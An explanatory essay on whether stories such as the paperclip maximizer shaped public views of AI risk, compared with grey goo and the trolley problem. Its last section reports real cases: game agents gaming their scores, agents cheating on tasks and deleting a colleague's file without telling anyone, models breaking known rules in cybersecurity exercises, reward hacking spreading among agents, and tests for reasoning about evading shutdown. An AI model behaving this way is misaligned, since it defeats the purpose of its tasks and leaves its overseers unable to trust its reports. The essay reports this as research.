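Pinker thinks that disaster scenarios are easy to imagine and always find an audience, and the introduction to his essay lists past examples, from Pandora, Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein to the population bomb, the Y2K bug and swarms of tiny machines that eat the world. The apprentice's place on the list shows a drawback of using an old tale to make a new danger familiar, which is that it also reminds listeners of earlier alarms that came to nothing. But the list mixes myths such as Pandora's box with real problems such as the Y2K bug. Programmers spent years correcting the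 dates that caused that bug, which is partly why New Year's Day in 2000 was quiet.

Mitchell also mentions science fiction, beginning with Isaac Asimov's robots, but her complaint is about evidence. She doesn't object to people speculating about how to align a superintelligence, but she thinks their speculation can't be a basis for policy until they understand intelligence much better. That objection deserves an answer. The general charge that the danger sounds like fiction doesn't, since many true things have appeared in fiction first.

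The nuclear scenario in the Associated Press article illustrates what evidence would look like. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, studied whether AI could cause nuclear weapons to be used. They concluded that it could not "at present," because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this might change if countries built AI into their launch decisions. Officials can check whether those safeguards still exist. They have nothing comparable to inspect in a story where a superintelligence covers the Earth with factories, so even someone who accepts the story's logic can fairly find it less useful than the other scenarios.

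### The reasons people give

If the stories made the danger seem fanciful, people who reject it should often say that it sounds like fiction. The research organization Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with a one-sentence statement from May 2023, signed by many AI scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An early survey by the organization found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. In a follow-up with new participants, 31.2 percent disagreed, and the researchers sorted their explanations by theme. Some people gave more than one reason.

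| Reason for disagreeing with the statement | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

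The last row represents two people, so there were about 340 in all, and only about ten of them mentioned science fiction. Those ten are less than one percent of everyone surveyed, including those who agreed with the statement.

The true share who find the danger fanciful is probably higher. Someone who wrote only that AI would not cause extinction may have thought the idea too silly to discuss. People are also poor judges of why they believe things, as the researchers acknowledge. The wording of the statement must have affected the answers too. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which encourages people to say that those are worse, and many also brought up climate change. The statement also contains no story, and respondents might have mentioned science fiction much more often if the survey had begun with the paperclip maximizer.

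Even so, the figures are evidence against the idea that absurd stories are a main cause of public disbelief. The most common objection was about priorities, which has little to do with the stories. Among participants who disagreed, 43.3 percent of those younger than the median age raised this objection, compared with 27.8 percent of the older ones, and there is no obvious reason the paperclip story would have affected the two groups so differently.

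More recent polling suggests the same, though it is less reliable. Franzen cites a September 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm aligned with the Democratic Party, in which 64 percent of about 2,300 people thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI. But even with a leading question, the figure would probably be much lower if two decades of the paperclip story had led the public to dismiss the danger as fanciful.

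### The same objections without the paperclips

Public critics are a better test than survey participants, because many of them certainly know the stories. Swoboda and colleagues collected skeptical arguments from newspapers, interviews and blogs and examined the three they considered most popular. One was the argument about checkpoints. The others were that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and that the real danger is human recklessness and malice, which people should reduce anyway. None of the three is that the danger is fanciful. However, the researchers relied on their own judgment to select the arguments, and some of the critics they quote do call the danger speculative or futuristic, usually before arguing that something else matters more.

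Mitchell, one of those critics, was answering Russell's story about the climate machine in 2019. She made nearly the same argument without a story in a 2024 newspaper interview, saying that she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values" and calling the danger very unlikely and speculative. Franzen's short summary of his own view does not mention paperclips either.

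Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied a much larger collection, Lex Fridman's podcast, which has hosted many of the leading figures on both sides. They used several language models to extract guests' reasoning from 493 episodes released between 2018 and 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, then compared them in pairs to see where the reasoning differed. About 40 percent of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, about 26 percent were about what will happen, and only 11 percent were about values.

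Ten speakers gave the optimists' most common reason, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Another reason was that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm, because it is designed rather than evolved. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argued that progress will be gradual and that defenses will keep up. For example, he expects people to have AI assistants that screen out manipulation by other AIs the way a filter screens out spam. Someone could hold any of these views without having heard of Midas or the paperclip maximizer.

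Koçak and her co-authors sorted premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. A feeling that something is silly fits none of these categories, so their method would miss it. A guest who found the paperclip maximizer laughable would probably not say so on a podcast. He might instead say that superintelligence is a long way off, which they would classify as a forecast.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who oppose the skeptics, classify skeptical arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism* by the mistake they thought each one made, so they had good reason to include weak ones. Their early categories cover arguments that the danger is too far away, that too much is uncertain, and that something else should come first. Science fiction comes up in these categories only in passing, in the claim that no clear path leads from present tools to "sci-fi-like horrors."

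They also discuss a comparison that the computer scientist Andrew Ng made famous, that worrying about dangerous AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They quote the reply that people are already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Skeptics evidently use vivid stories too. Ng's makes the danger seem remote without a silly plot, and it suggests waiting as the remedy.

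This evidence makes it unlikely that the stories created the main objections, though they may have shaped how critics made them. Pinker's charge of self-refutation depends on an AI that blunders, and Narayanan and Kapoor's example depends on a robot that takes an order literally. Both would have been harder to write against the four plain premises about capable agents, differing goals, power and success. Critics may also have rejected the danger first and then picked the most ridiculous example of it to attack.

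### From wicked machines to indifferent ones

There is a good case that the absurdity has helped. Before the paperclips, the familiar dangerous machine was a robot that hated its makers, and people could dismiss it by pointing out that computers have no feelings. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 5 percent of those who disagreed with the statement said that AI was incapable of causing extinction, typically because it would not be sentient or have emotions. The machine in the paperclip story needs neither to be dangerous. Many of the 8.8 percent who expected people to keep control seem to have thought that a computer can do only what someone tells it to. In the factory version, the machine does what it was told and the result is still a disaster. More people gave reasons that the stories address than complained of science fiction, although nobody has tested whether hearing the stories would change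 their minds.

Even a critic like Pinker understands the difference. He separates "the original sci-fi dystopia," in which computers seek to dominate us, from a newer one in which they do it by accident while pursuing a goal we gave them, and he argues against each on its own terms. He would not have learned that distinction from most films about robots. The Associated Press reporters also told their readers that a disaster from misalignment would not come from malicious intent.

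The absurdity may also be why people remember the paperclip example. Minsky's machine, which takes over the Earth to prove the Riemann hypothesis, makes much the same point with a sensible goal. Bostrom included both machines in *Superintelligence*, but only the paperclip maximizer became famous. A popular game and several news stories have since added to its fame, so absurdity may not explain all of the difference, though it is presumably part of why writers chose paperclips over the hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor think the scenario rests on dubious assumptions, but they used it to explain their own position because it is famous.

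Some people remember the paperclip maximizer but miss its lesson about indifference. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online forum discussion of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, contrasts harmless robots such as C-3PO from *Star Wars* with "powerful, malignant AIs like the paperclip maximizer." The writer uses the story as shorthand but treats its indifferent machine as a villain.

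## How did imagined examples fare in other public debates?

Invented scenarios have come to stand for the dangers of at least two other technologies. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that copy themselves until they crowd out all life, which became famous as "grey goo." Thirty years later, people arguing about self-driving cars kept returning to the example of a car that has to choose whom to kill.

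### Grey goo

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* proposed "assemblers," machines the size of large molecules that would build things, including more assemblers, by putting molecules exactly where needed. Drexler imagined that an assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself and that every copy then made copies of its own. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become about 69 billion. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, although he added that they would run out of raw material long before that.

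Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, quotes Drexler's warning that artificial plants might out-compete real ones and fill the world with "an inedible foliage." The machines in his scenario need no malice to do harm, as with the paperclip maximizer, but they don't have to be intelligent.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had included the worst-case scenario because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the risks.

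According to the science writer Philip Ball, in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, grey goo didn't really reach the public until 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that people should perhaps give up some technologies. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, about a murderous swarm, followed in 2002.

### "You have scared our children"

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. Smalley was a leading campaigner for nanotechnology research but thought assemblers were impossible. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

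*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) describes the letters the two men exchanged about this in a chemists' magazine. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He said a machine would hold two reactive molecules in the right position and let them react, and he cited enzymes as evidence that molecular devices could do precise chemistry. Smalley answered that the enzymes we know of work only in water, and that living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said he had in mind something more like a factory, with computers and conveyors. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably this way.

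After arguing about chemistry, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 students near Houston and had read 30 of their essays. Nearly half assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. His evidence was weak, because these were the 30 best essays out of hundreds on why the writer was a "nanogeek," and such students had probably read more science fiction than most.

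The New Atlantis (2004) judged that the exchange had settled nothing and that the two had talked past each other. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat it as part of a struggle over whose research counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for the field. That helps to explain why Smalley brought up the children. He believed that talk of disaster threatened public support for research, so he had a practical reason to want grey goo to be impossible, though his chemical reasons for thinking it was could still be right.

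The grey goo scenario certainly made Drexler easier to dismiss. Physics World reported in August 2004 that many scientists considered his tiny robots too absurd to be worth discussing. Drexler thought that researchers who wanted to distance their work from grey goo had ended up denying his underlying ideas, which he considered sound. But Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, gives other reasons for mainstream scientists' distrust. Drexler had never belonged to any of the relevant scientific communities, and people associated him with cryonics and other fringe movements. He might therefore have had trouble with chemists even if his worst case had been milder. Jones, a physicist who took part in these debates, thinks it a serious mistake that some popular histories leave Drexler out.

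### The prince and the particles

In Britain the scare began with *The Big Down*, an 80-page study of nanotechnology by the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organization. Prince Charles ordered several copies, and in the spring of 2003 his concern became front-page news, with headlines about grey goo. The ETC Group complained in *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) that only four of the 80 pages discussed the kind of manufacturing that could lead to grey goo.

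The Prince of Wales did not explain himself in public for more than a year. In *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, he then denied that he had ever used the phrase or believed in the scenario, which he said belonged in science fiction. He asked instead who would own the new techniques, who would be liable if they did harm, and why only about 5 percent of the European Union's nanotechnology funding went to environmental, social and ethical questions.

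The most pressing neglected question was toxicity. A substance that is harmless in larger pieces can be poisonous as particles less than 100 nanometers across, and manufacturers were already putting particles this small into sunscreens and cosmetics. The ETC Group had been calling for a moratorium on them since 2002. By mid-2004, according to ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004), scientists had published only a handful of toxicity studies. One found that buckyballs, the best-known molecules Smalley had helped to discover, caused brain damage in fish.

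The grey goo story seems to have brought some attention to the real risks of nanotechnology, although it probably crowded them out of the headlines for a few weeks in 2003. In June of that year, the science journalist Roger Highfield noted that the popular press had ignored these risks until Prince Charles took an interest, and that one tabloid then told its readers about the nanotechnology in their skin cream.

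The sensible worry, that nanoparticles might be toxic, soon displaced the one about grey goo. Rip and van Amerom, in *Emerging de facto agendas surrounding nanotechnology*, date the decisive change to May 2004, when Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, compared the risks of carbon nanotubes with those of asbestos. In July the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written jointly with the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for urgent research on nanoparticles and recommended rules to limit people's exposure, but discussed grey goo only in an annex. The worry about toxicity had some advantages, since products containing nanoparticles were on sale, researchers could test the particles on fish, and insurers stood to lose money.

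There is also little sign that the public was as frightened as scientists feared. The prince cited a Royal Society survey in which only 29 percent of people recognized the word "nanotechnology," and those who did were generally positive about it. In June 2004 the ETC Group searched the web for pages that mentioned Drexler, Crichton, goo and fear. Of the 60 it found, only two treated grey goo as a serious threat. Most of the rest came from sources like *Nature*, *The Economist*, an industry newsletter and testimony to legislators, in which people worried about what the public might think. The search terms favored that kind of page, and the ETC Group may have been biased, since it enjoyed embarrassing the industry. Still, the example suggests that when experts complain that a story about AI has misled the public, someone should check whether the public has heard it.

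### Drexler's second thoughts

In June 2004 the journal *Nanotechnology* published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing," a paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler. They still thought self-copying machines were possible, but argued that nobody needed them. A desktop factory could join small parts into larger ones, and even make the parts for another factory, without containing anything able to survive on its own. Such a factory would be simpler to design and more efficient, so nobody had a good reason to take on the difficult engineering of a runaway replicator.

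Newspapers reported that the world was safe. They mostly overlooked the paper's warning that the same factories could make ordinary, non-copying weapons in enormous quantities, which the paper treated as a far more serious danger. Journalists wrote about grey goo even when Drexler was trying to retire the scenario, so it did draw attention away from another danger, though that was his own main concern and not toxicity.

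Drexler called the scenario an "obsolete distraction." He regretted its name, though not having discussed risks, and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less notice. He also wished he had sooner described a machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer, so that people would have pictured that instead of a swarm. They might then have asked what its owners would make with it.

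### The car that has to choose

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, in a paper about abortion. In her example, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it from a track where it will kill five people onto one where it will kill one. Foot wanted to know why turning the tram seems permissible when killing one person to save five often doesn't.

Self-driving cars appeared to turn the trolley problem into an engineering question, because somebody would have to decide in advance what the car should do. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) that 76 percent of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In other surveys, participants liked the idea of other people buying such cars but preferred for themselves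 a car that would protect its passengers.

That year the same researchers and several colleagues opened a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a car that could not stop in time and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The possible victims differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, and in whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment*, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, analyzed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, though the gap was smaller in a group of mainly Asian countries and larger in much of Latin America.

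The players had chosen to visit the site, and many were young men. They also had no way to say that age shouldn't matter. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people that option in 2020, most took it. Awad and his colleagues did not want governments simply to adopt the results. They pointed out that a German ethics commission had already ruled out choosing victims by age or sex, and Germany wrote a similar rule into its law on driverless cars in 2021. The dilemma therefore had at least one practical result, a rule against programming cars to follow preferences the website had measured.

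Engineers tended to find the trolley problem a strange way to think about self-driving cars. Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's cars, told the *Guardian* in 2016 that the answer was almost always to "slam on the brakes." If a car's sensors can compare the ages of the people in its path, it has usually had time to slow down. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that the trolley problem treats every outcome as certain, whereas a car has to act on probabilities. The trolley problem also sets aside legal responsibility, which matters a great deal when a company has sold the car.

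Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had a good reply: the choice remains even when it becomes a matter of probabilities. Suppose a car passing a cyclist can move half a meter closer to a truck in the next lane. This lowers the cyclist's chance of dying from 3 in 100 million to 1 in 100 million, and raises the passenger's from 1 to 2 in 100 million. No single pass looks like a dilemma, but over a billion passes the policy saves 20 cyclists and kills 10 more passengers, and somebody has to decide whether to adopt it. The trolley problem raises the same kind of question, but its failed brake and row of doomed pedestrians make the question seem frivolous.

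### Crashes without a dilemma

Seven months before the Moral Machine results appeared, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movement. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee who was supposed to be watching the road was looking away, and the investigators also criticized Uber's safety management.

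The car's perception failed, and it never weighed her life against anyone else's. The trolley problem assumes that a car detects everything correctly and only has to decide whose life matters more.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then misjudged the type of collision and pulled over, as it was programmed to do, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had withheld information, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis at the end of 2024.

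Crashes like these gave the debate a real victim and somebody to blame, which Best found in most campaigns about social problems. They also changed the remedies under discussion. A ranking of whose life matters most would not have saved Herzberg. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which helps the regulators find faulty software or a careless company.

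### How far the comparison goes

Drexler's trouble with grey goo closely resembles Yudkowsky's with paperclips. Each found that the public remembered the image but not the argument, and each proposed a duller name too late for it to catch on. The trolley problem is more like the King Midas story. Both rest on the assumption that a machine will do exactly what people tell it to, so the only difficulty is deciding what to tell it.

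Drexler came to see the danger of grey goo as a distraction because engineers could get everything they wanted without the dangerous part. A skeptic might predict that the AI stories will end the same way. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to show that systems unable to pursue goals by themselves are cheaper and more useful than agents. For now, companies are building agents because customers want work done without supervision. Yudkowsky's complaint about the factory version is also much narrower than Drexler's retraction. He thinks people have misunderstood how the machine would get its goal, but he is as convinced as ever that it would kill everyone.

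Another important difference is whether events later tested the imagined example. Nobody has built an assembler, so grey goo faded without a test. Self-driving cars did reach the roads, and investigators could compare each crash with the dilemma people had imagined. AI is more like the cars, since systems already in use fail in ways that researchers can study. But the AI stories are about a failure that, unlike a car crash, would leave nobody alive to investigate it. Smaller failures can correct these stories only if the large one would have similar causes.

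## Do real AI failures resemble the stories, and are they replacing them?

Long before language models, AI systems were doing what their designers asked for instead of what the designers wanted, much as in the Midas story. Recent failures of language models fit the stories less well, because these models usually understand what people want but sometimes don't do it. Since about 2025, campaigners have also used real incidents and new fiction where they might once have used the paperclip maximizer.

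### Boats, claws and flowers

The classic case dates from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course and earn extra points for hitting targets. They used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not want.

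*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the boat race along with 25 other surprises, most of which came directly from the researchers involved. In one, researchers trained an agent to grasp objects with a robot claw by having people watch pairs of short clips and choose the one that looked closer to success. The viewers saw the scene from only one angle, and the agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to grasp the object without doing so. The agent had learned to do what people would judge favorably, even though nobody had written a careless objective.

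Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and, to make it explore, rewarded it whenever the screen looked different from any it had seen before. The agent soon left its first room, but then stopped at a spot in the starting town where rippling water, moving flowers and people walking about kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent explored the rest of the map.

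A third case comes from StarCraft II, a war game in which researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units had shields that grew back, and the agents learned to leave those units alive and earn more reward by damaging the shields again. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has 100 points of health and 80 of shield, every point of damage earns one point of reward, and a kill earns 20 more. Killing the enemy at once earns 200 points. Stripping the shield three times, and letting it recover in between, earns 240, and the agents can keep going.

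All these cases fit Stuart Russell's reading of Midas, in which the machine sacrifices whatever the objective leaves out. The boat also resembles the paperclip maximizer, since there was no score at which it would stop. But the agents had no information beyond their games. The boat's agent had no way to learn that people race to win, so its behavior can't refute Steven Pinker's doubt that a truly intelligent machine would do something so pointless. The failures were also easy to correct. Whidden only had to change a number, and the robot's trainers added visual cues that helped people judge depth.

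The collection can't show how common such failures are, because Dharna and colleagues chose their cases for being surprising, which is also why people retell the story of the burning boat. Such surprises may well be commonplace, as the collection claims, but finding out would require testing many systems, including those that do nothing memorable.

### Asking a model about paperclips

The text used to train language models includes descriptions of the paperclip maximizer and people's opinions of it. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall decisions that machines had made in 824 films, novels and other works, and to turn them into questions with several possible answers. The works included *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The question based on Bostrom's book describes an AI built to optimize paperclip production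 that could convert all atoms, including those in humans, into paperclips.

Google's Gemini, following a written list of rules, rejected both answers that put paperclips first. It accepted the other five, such as asking its makers for guidance or finding a method that harmed nobody. The people who answered the question agreed with it on all seven. Over the whole test, Gemini's judgments matched people's 95.8 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for the decisions of the fictional machines.

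A model that knows what people value can still give terrible answers if someone instructs it badly. Without the rules, the match fell to 79.4 percent. Adding a hostile prompt lowered it to 23.3 percent, about the same as for the fictional machines, and putting the rules back raised it to 92.3 percent.

Even the good answers show only that the model can recognize a decent choice. The question already includes the fact that some of the atoms belong to people, the kind of thing Midas failed to consider. An agent that ran a factory for months would have to notice such things for itself. The model also gave up nothing by choosing an answer, as when Thorstad asked GPT-4o how it would cure cancer.

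Yufei He and colleagues took a different approach in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), which introduced a test called InstrumentalEval. Its 76 tasks check whether a model's answers contain reasoning about means such as evading shutdown, copying itself, hacking, or hiding unwanted behavior. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the test to follow a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training:

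| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25% |
| After learning which of two answers is preferred | 38% |
| Early in training on problems with checkable answers | 46% |
| At the end of that training | 12% |

The final drop counts against the idea that a model will favor such means more as developers reward it more for results. A preliminary test of a larger version of the model also found a drop, from 36 to 22 percent. The early peak is less certain. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second AI model judge the same answers, the two judges agreed on only 55 percent of them at the peak, little better than chance, compared with 88 percent at the end.

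The result is also weak evidence about agents that would benefit from power. A model learning to solve mathematics problems gets no extra reward for acquiring computers or avoiding shutdown, so its training gives it no incentive to do either. A better way to test convergence would be to train agents on long tasks in which extra resources help, then check whether they also seek resources in other settings.

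### Knowing the rules and breaking them

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the kind of count that a collection of surprises can't provide. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. These are some of the results:

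| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Like Midas's wish, the request covered only part of what mattered. But if asked, a language model would very likely have answered that deleting a colleague's work was a bad way to save space.

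The variation between models is the most informative part of these results. Two models from the same company differ almost eightfold, so cheating can't be a fixed property of the technology, and developers' choices probably matter a great deal. The stories don't show this variation, since each has only one machine or one spell. The order of the best models is less informative because the estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Even at a rate of 0.8 percent, a company that gave an agent 10,000 similar tasks should expect it to cheat about 80 times.

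The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in cybersecurity exercises that had explicit rules. It did not prompt any model to cheat, but according to The Decoder, every leading model it tested tried to. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. The institute used another AI to search the records for cheating and treats its figures as minimums because the search may have missed some cases.

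No agent in the stories behaves like this. Goethe's broom gives no sign of understanding anything, and Bostrom's machine understands people but has no reason to care. The models in these exercises are more like an employee who can recite the expense rules but still claims for a private dinner. The comparison has limits, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its action, so "knowing" the rule here means only that the model stated it correctly. Still, wording the rules more clearly would do little for a model that has already repeated them accurately.

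Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents heard that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, a third of them cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most also copied a cheat labeled "rejected." On a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those who had not.

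The splinters of the apprentice's broom also multiply, but they carry water because the first broom did. Vaid's agents, by contrast, changed their behavior after seeing what others had done. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Agents that work closely together may therefore be poor guards for one another, which matters for the argument that people could use some AIs to restrain others. However, the instructions put unusual weight on passing the tests, and an agent whose only job was to inspect the others might behave differently.

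### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

The paperclip maximizer never wavers. If real systems fail mainly through confusion, it may be a poor guide even to much more capable ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into something they could measure by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose people want exactly 100 paperclips from each run:

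| Machine | Paperclips per run | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Mixed | 104 or 112, equally often | 64 | 16 | 20% |

The steady machine behaves as if it had the wrong goal. The erratic one is right on average and wrong every time.

The researchers tested models from 2025 on science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each, adapting the formula to each kind of task. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain it. In one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on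 the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the paperclip story describes the wrong kind of failure. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If an improved model cuts its squared bias from 60 to 5 and its variance from 40 to 10, its total error falls from 100 to 15, but its incoherence rises from 40 to 67 percent. People would also care more about what the remaining bias consisted of than about its share of the total.

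A more serious problem is that most of these tasks have a known right answer, and a wrong answer to a science question serves no goal. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its views (August 2025 version), argues that any system able to finish a long task in a surprising world must keep returning to its objective when something gets in the way. Both claims could be true, because incoherent agents may lose track of what they are doing and fail at long tasks, while agents that keep track succeed. Agents that pursue the wrong goal steadily enough to be dangerous would then account for few of today's errors but become more common as agents improved.

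### How well does each story fit?

The evidence supports parts of every story:

| Story | What real systems do | What they have not done |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer, factory version | Game-playing agents push a score up without limit | Turned an ordinary order into a catastrophe |
| Paperclip maximizer, laboratory version | Some models come out of training with a tendency to cheat that nobody chose | Shown one steady goal that drives everything they do |
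| King Midas | Designers reward something that leaves out part of what they want | Been unable, in the case of language models, to name the missing part |
| Sorcerer's apprentice | Agents go on working, and their faults spread, when nobody is watching | Kept going after their owners cut off their computing power |
| Genie and monkey's paw | Agents satisfy the wording of a test and defeat its purpose | Granted wishes in order to teach people a lesson |

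The laboratory version probably comes closest to the way developers now build AI, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the faults researchers have found are tendencies that appear in only some runs, and better training seems able to reduce them. Someone who had heard only the paperclip story wouldn't expect the faults to be intermittent or reducible. The stories also start with a machine already far beyond human control, so the safe behavior of weaker systems can't refute them and can only show whether the causes they describe are present.

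### What MIRI uses instead

Reporters still use the old examples. The Associated Press led its list of doomsday scenarios with paperclips in September 2026, and Live Science published Toby Walsh's piece on Midas in December. Campaigners now use them less. MIRI's *The Problem* doesn't mention paperclips, although MIRI did more than any other organization to make the example famous.

The essay uses several comparisons instead. Stockfish, the leading chess program, shows that a machine can pursue a goal relentlessly and take an opponent's pieces without hating anyone. A tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer shows that training can change an animal's behavior without making it care about people. Crabgrass on a construction site stands for humanity, which a superintelligence might destroy without much thought. Each comparison covers a different part of the argument, so a reader can reject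 one and still accept the others.

Comparing AI to the chess engine Stockfish or to a tiger has problems too. Stockfish has exactly the goal its programmers gave it, and it stops when the game ends. A tiger that eats its trainer brings back the image of a savage machine, which the paperclip story had removed. The essay itself lists relying too much on analogies as one of the mistakes people make about AI.

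MIRI also rejects the Midas story almost explicitly. It grants that "be careful what you wish for" describes one real problem, but says developers are not on course for that kind of catastrophe because they are nowhere near able to make a wish that a superintelligence would carry out. It thinks nobody can guess the machine's final goal or predict in detail what it would do.

It is hard to warn the public honestly about AI, because audiences want to know what would happen and the details are unknowable. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said in 2026 that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey. The paperclip maximizer was one way around this problem, since people understood that the paperclips were only a placeholder.

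Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a different kind of failure in "What failure looks like" (2019). He thought the usual image of one powerful machine taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong. In the first half of his account, people train AIs on whatever they can measure, and society slowly loses its ability to pursue goals that are harder to measure. A police force, for instance, might reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. In the second half, some AIs learn to seek influence because it helps them do well in training. They behave well until a crisis, when many of them fail at once.

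Agents that game their tests and copy each other's cheats resemble Christiano's scenario more than they resemble a paperclip maximizer. His scenario never became a popular example, perhaps because it doesn't feature a particular machine or end in a scene that people can retell.

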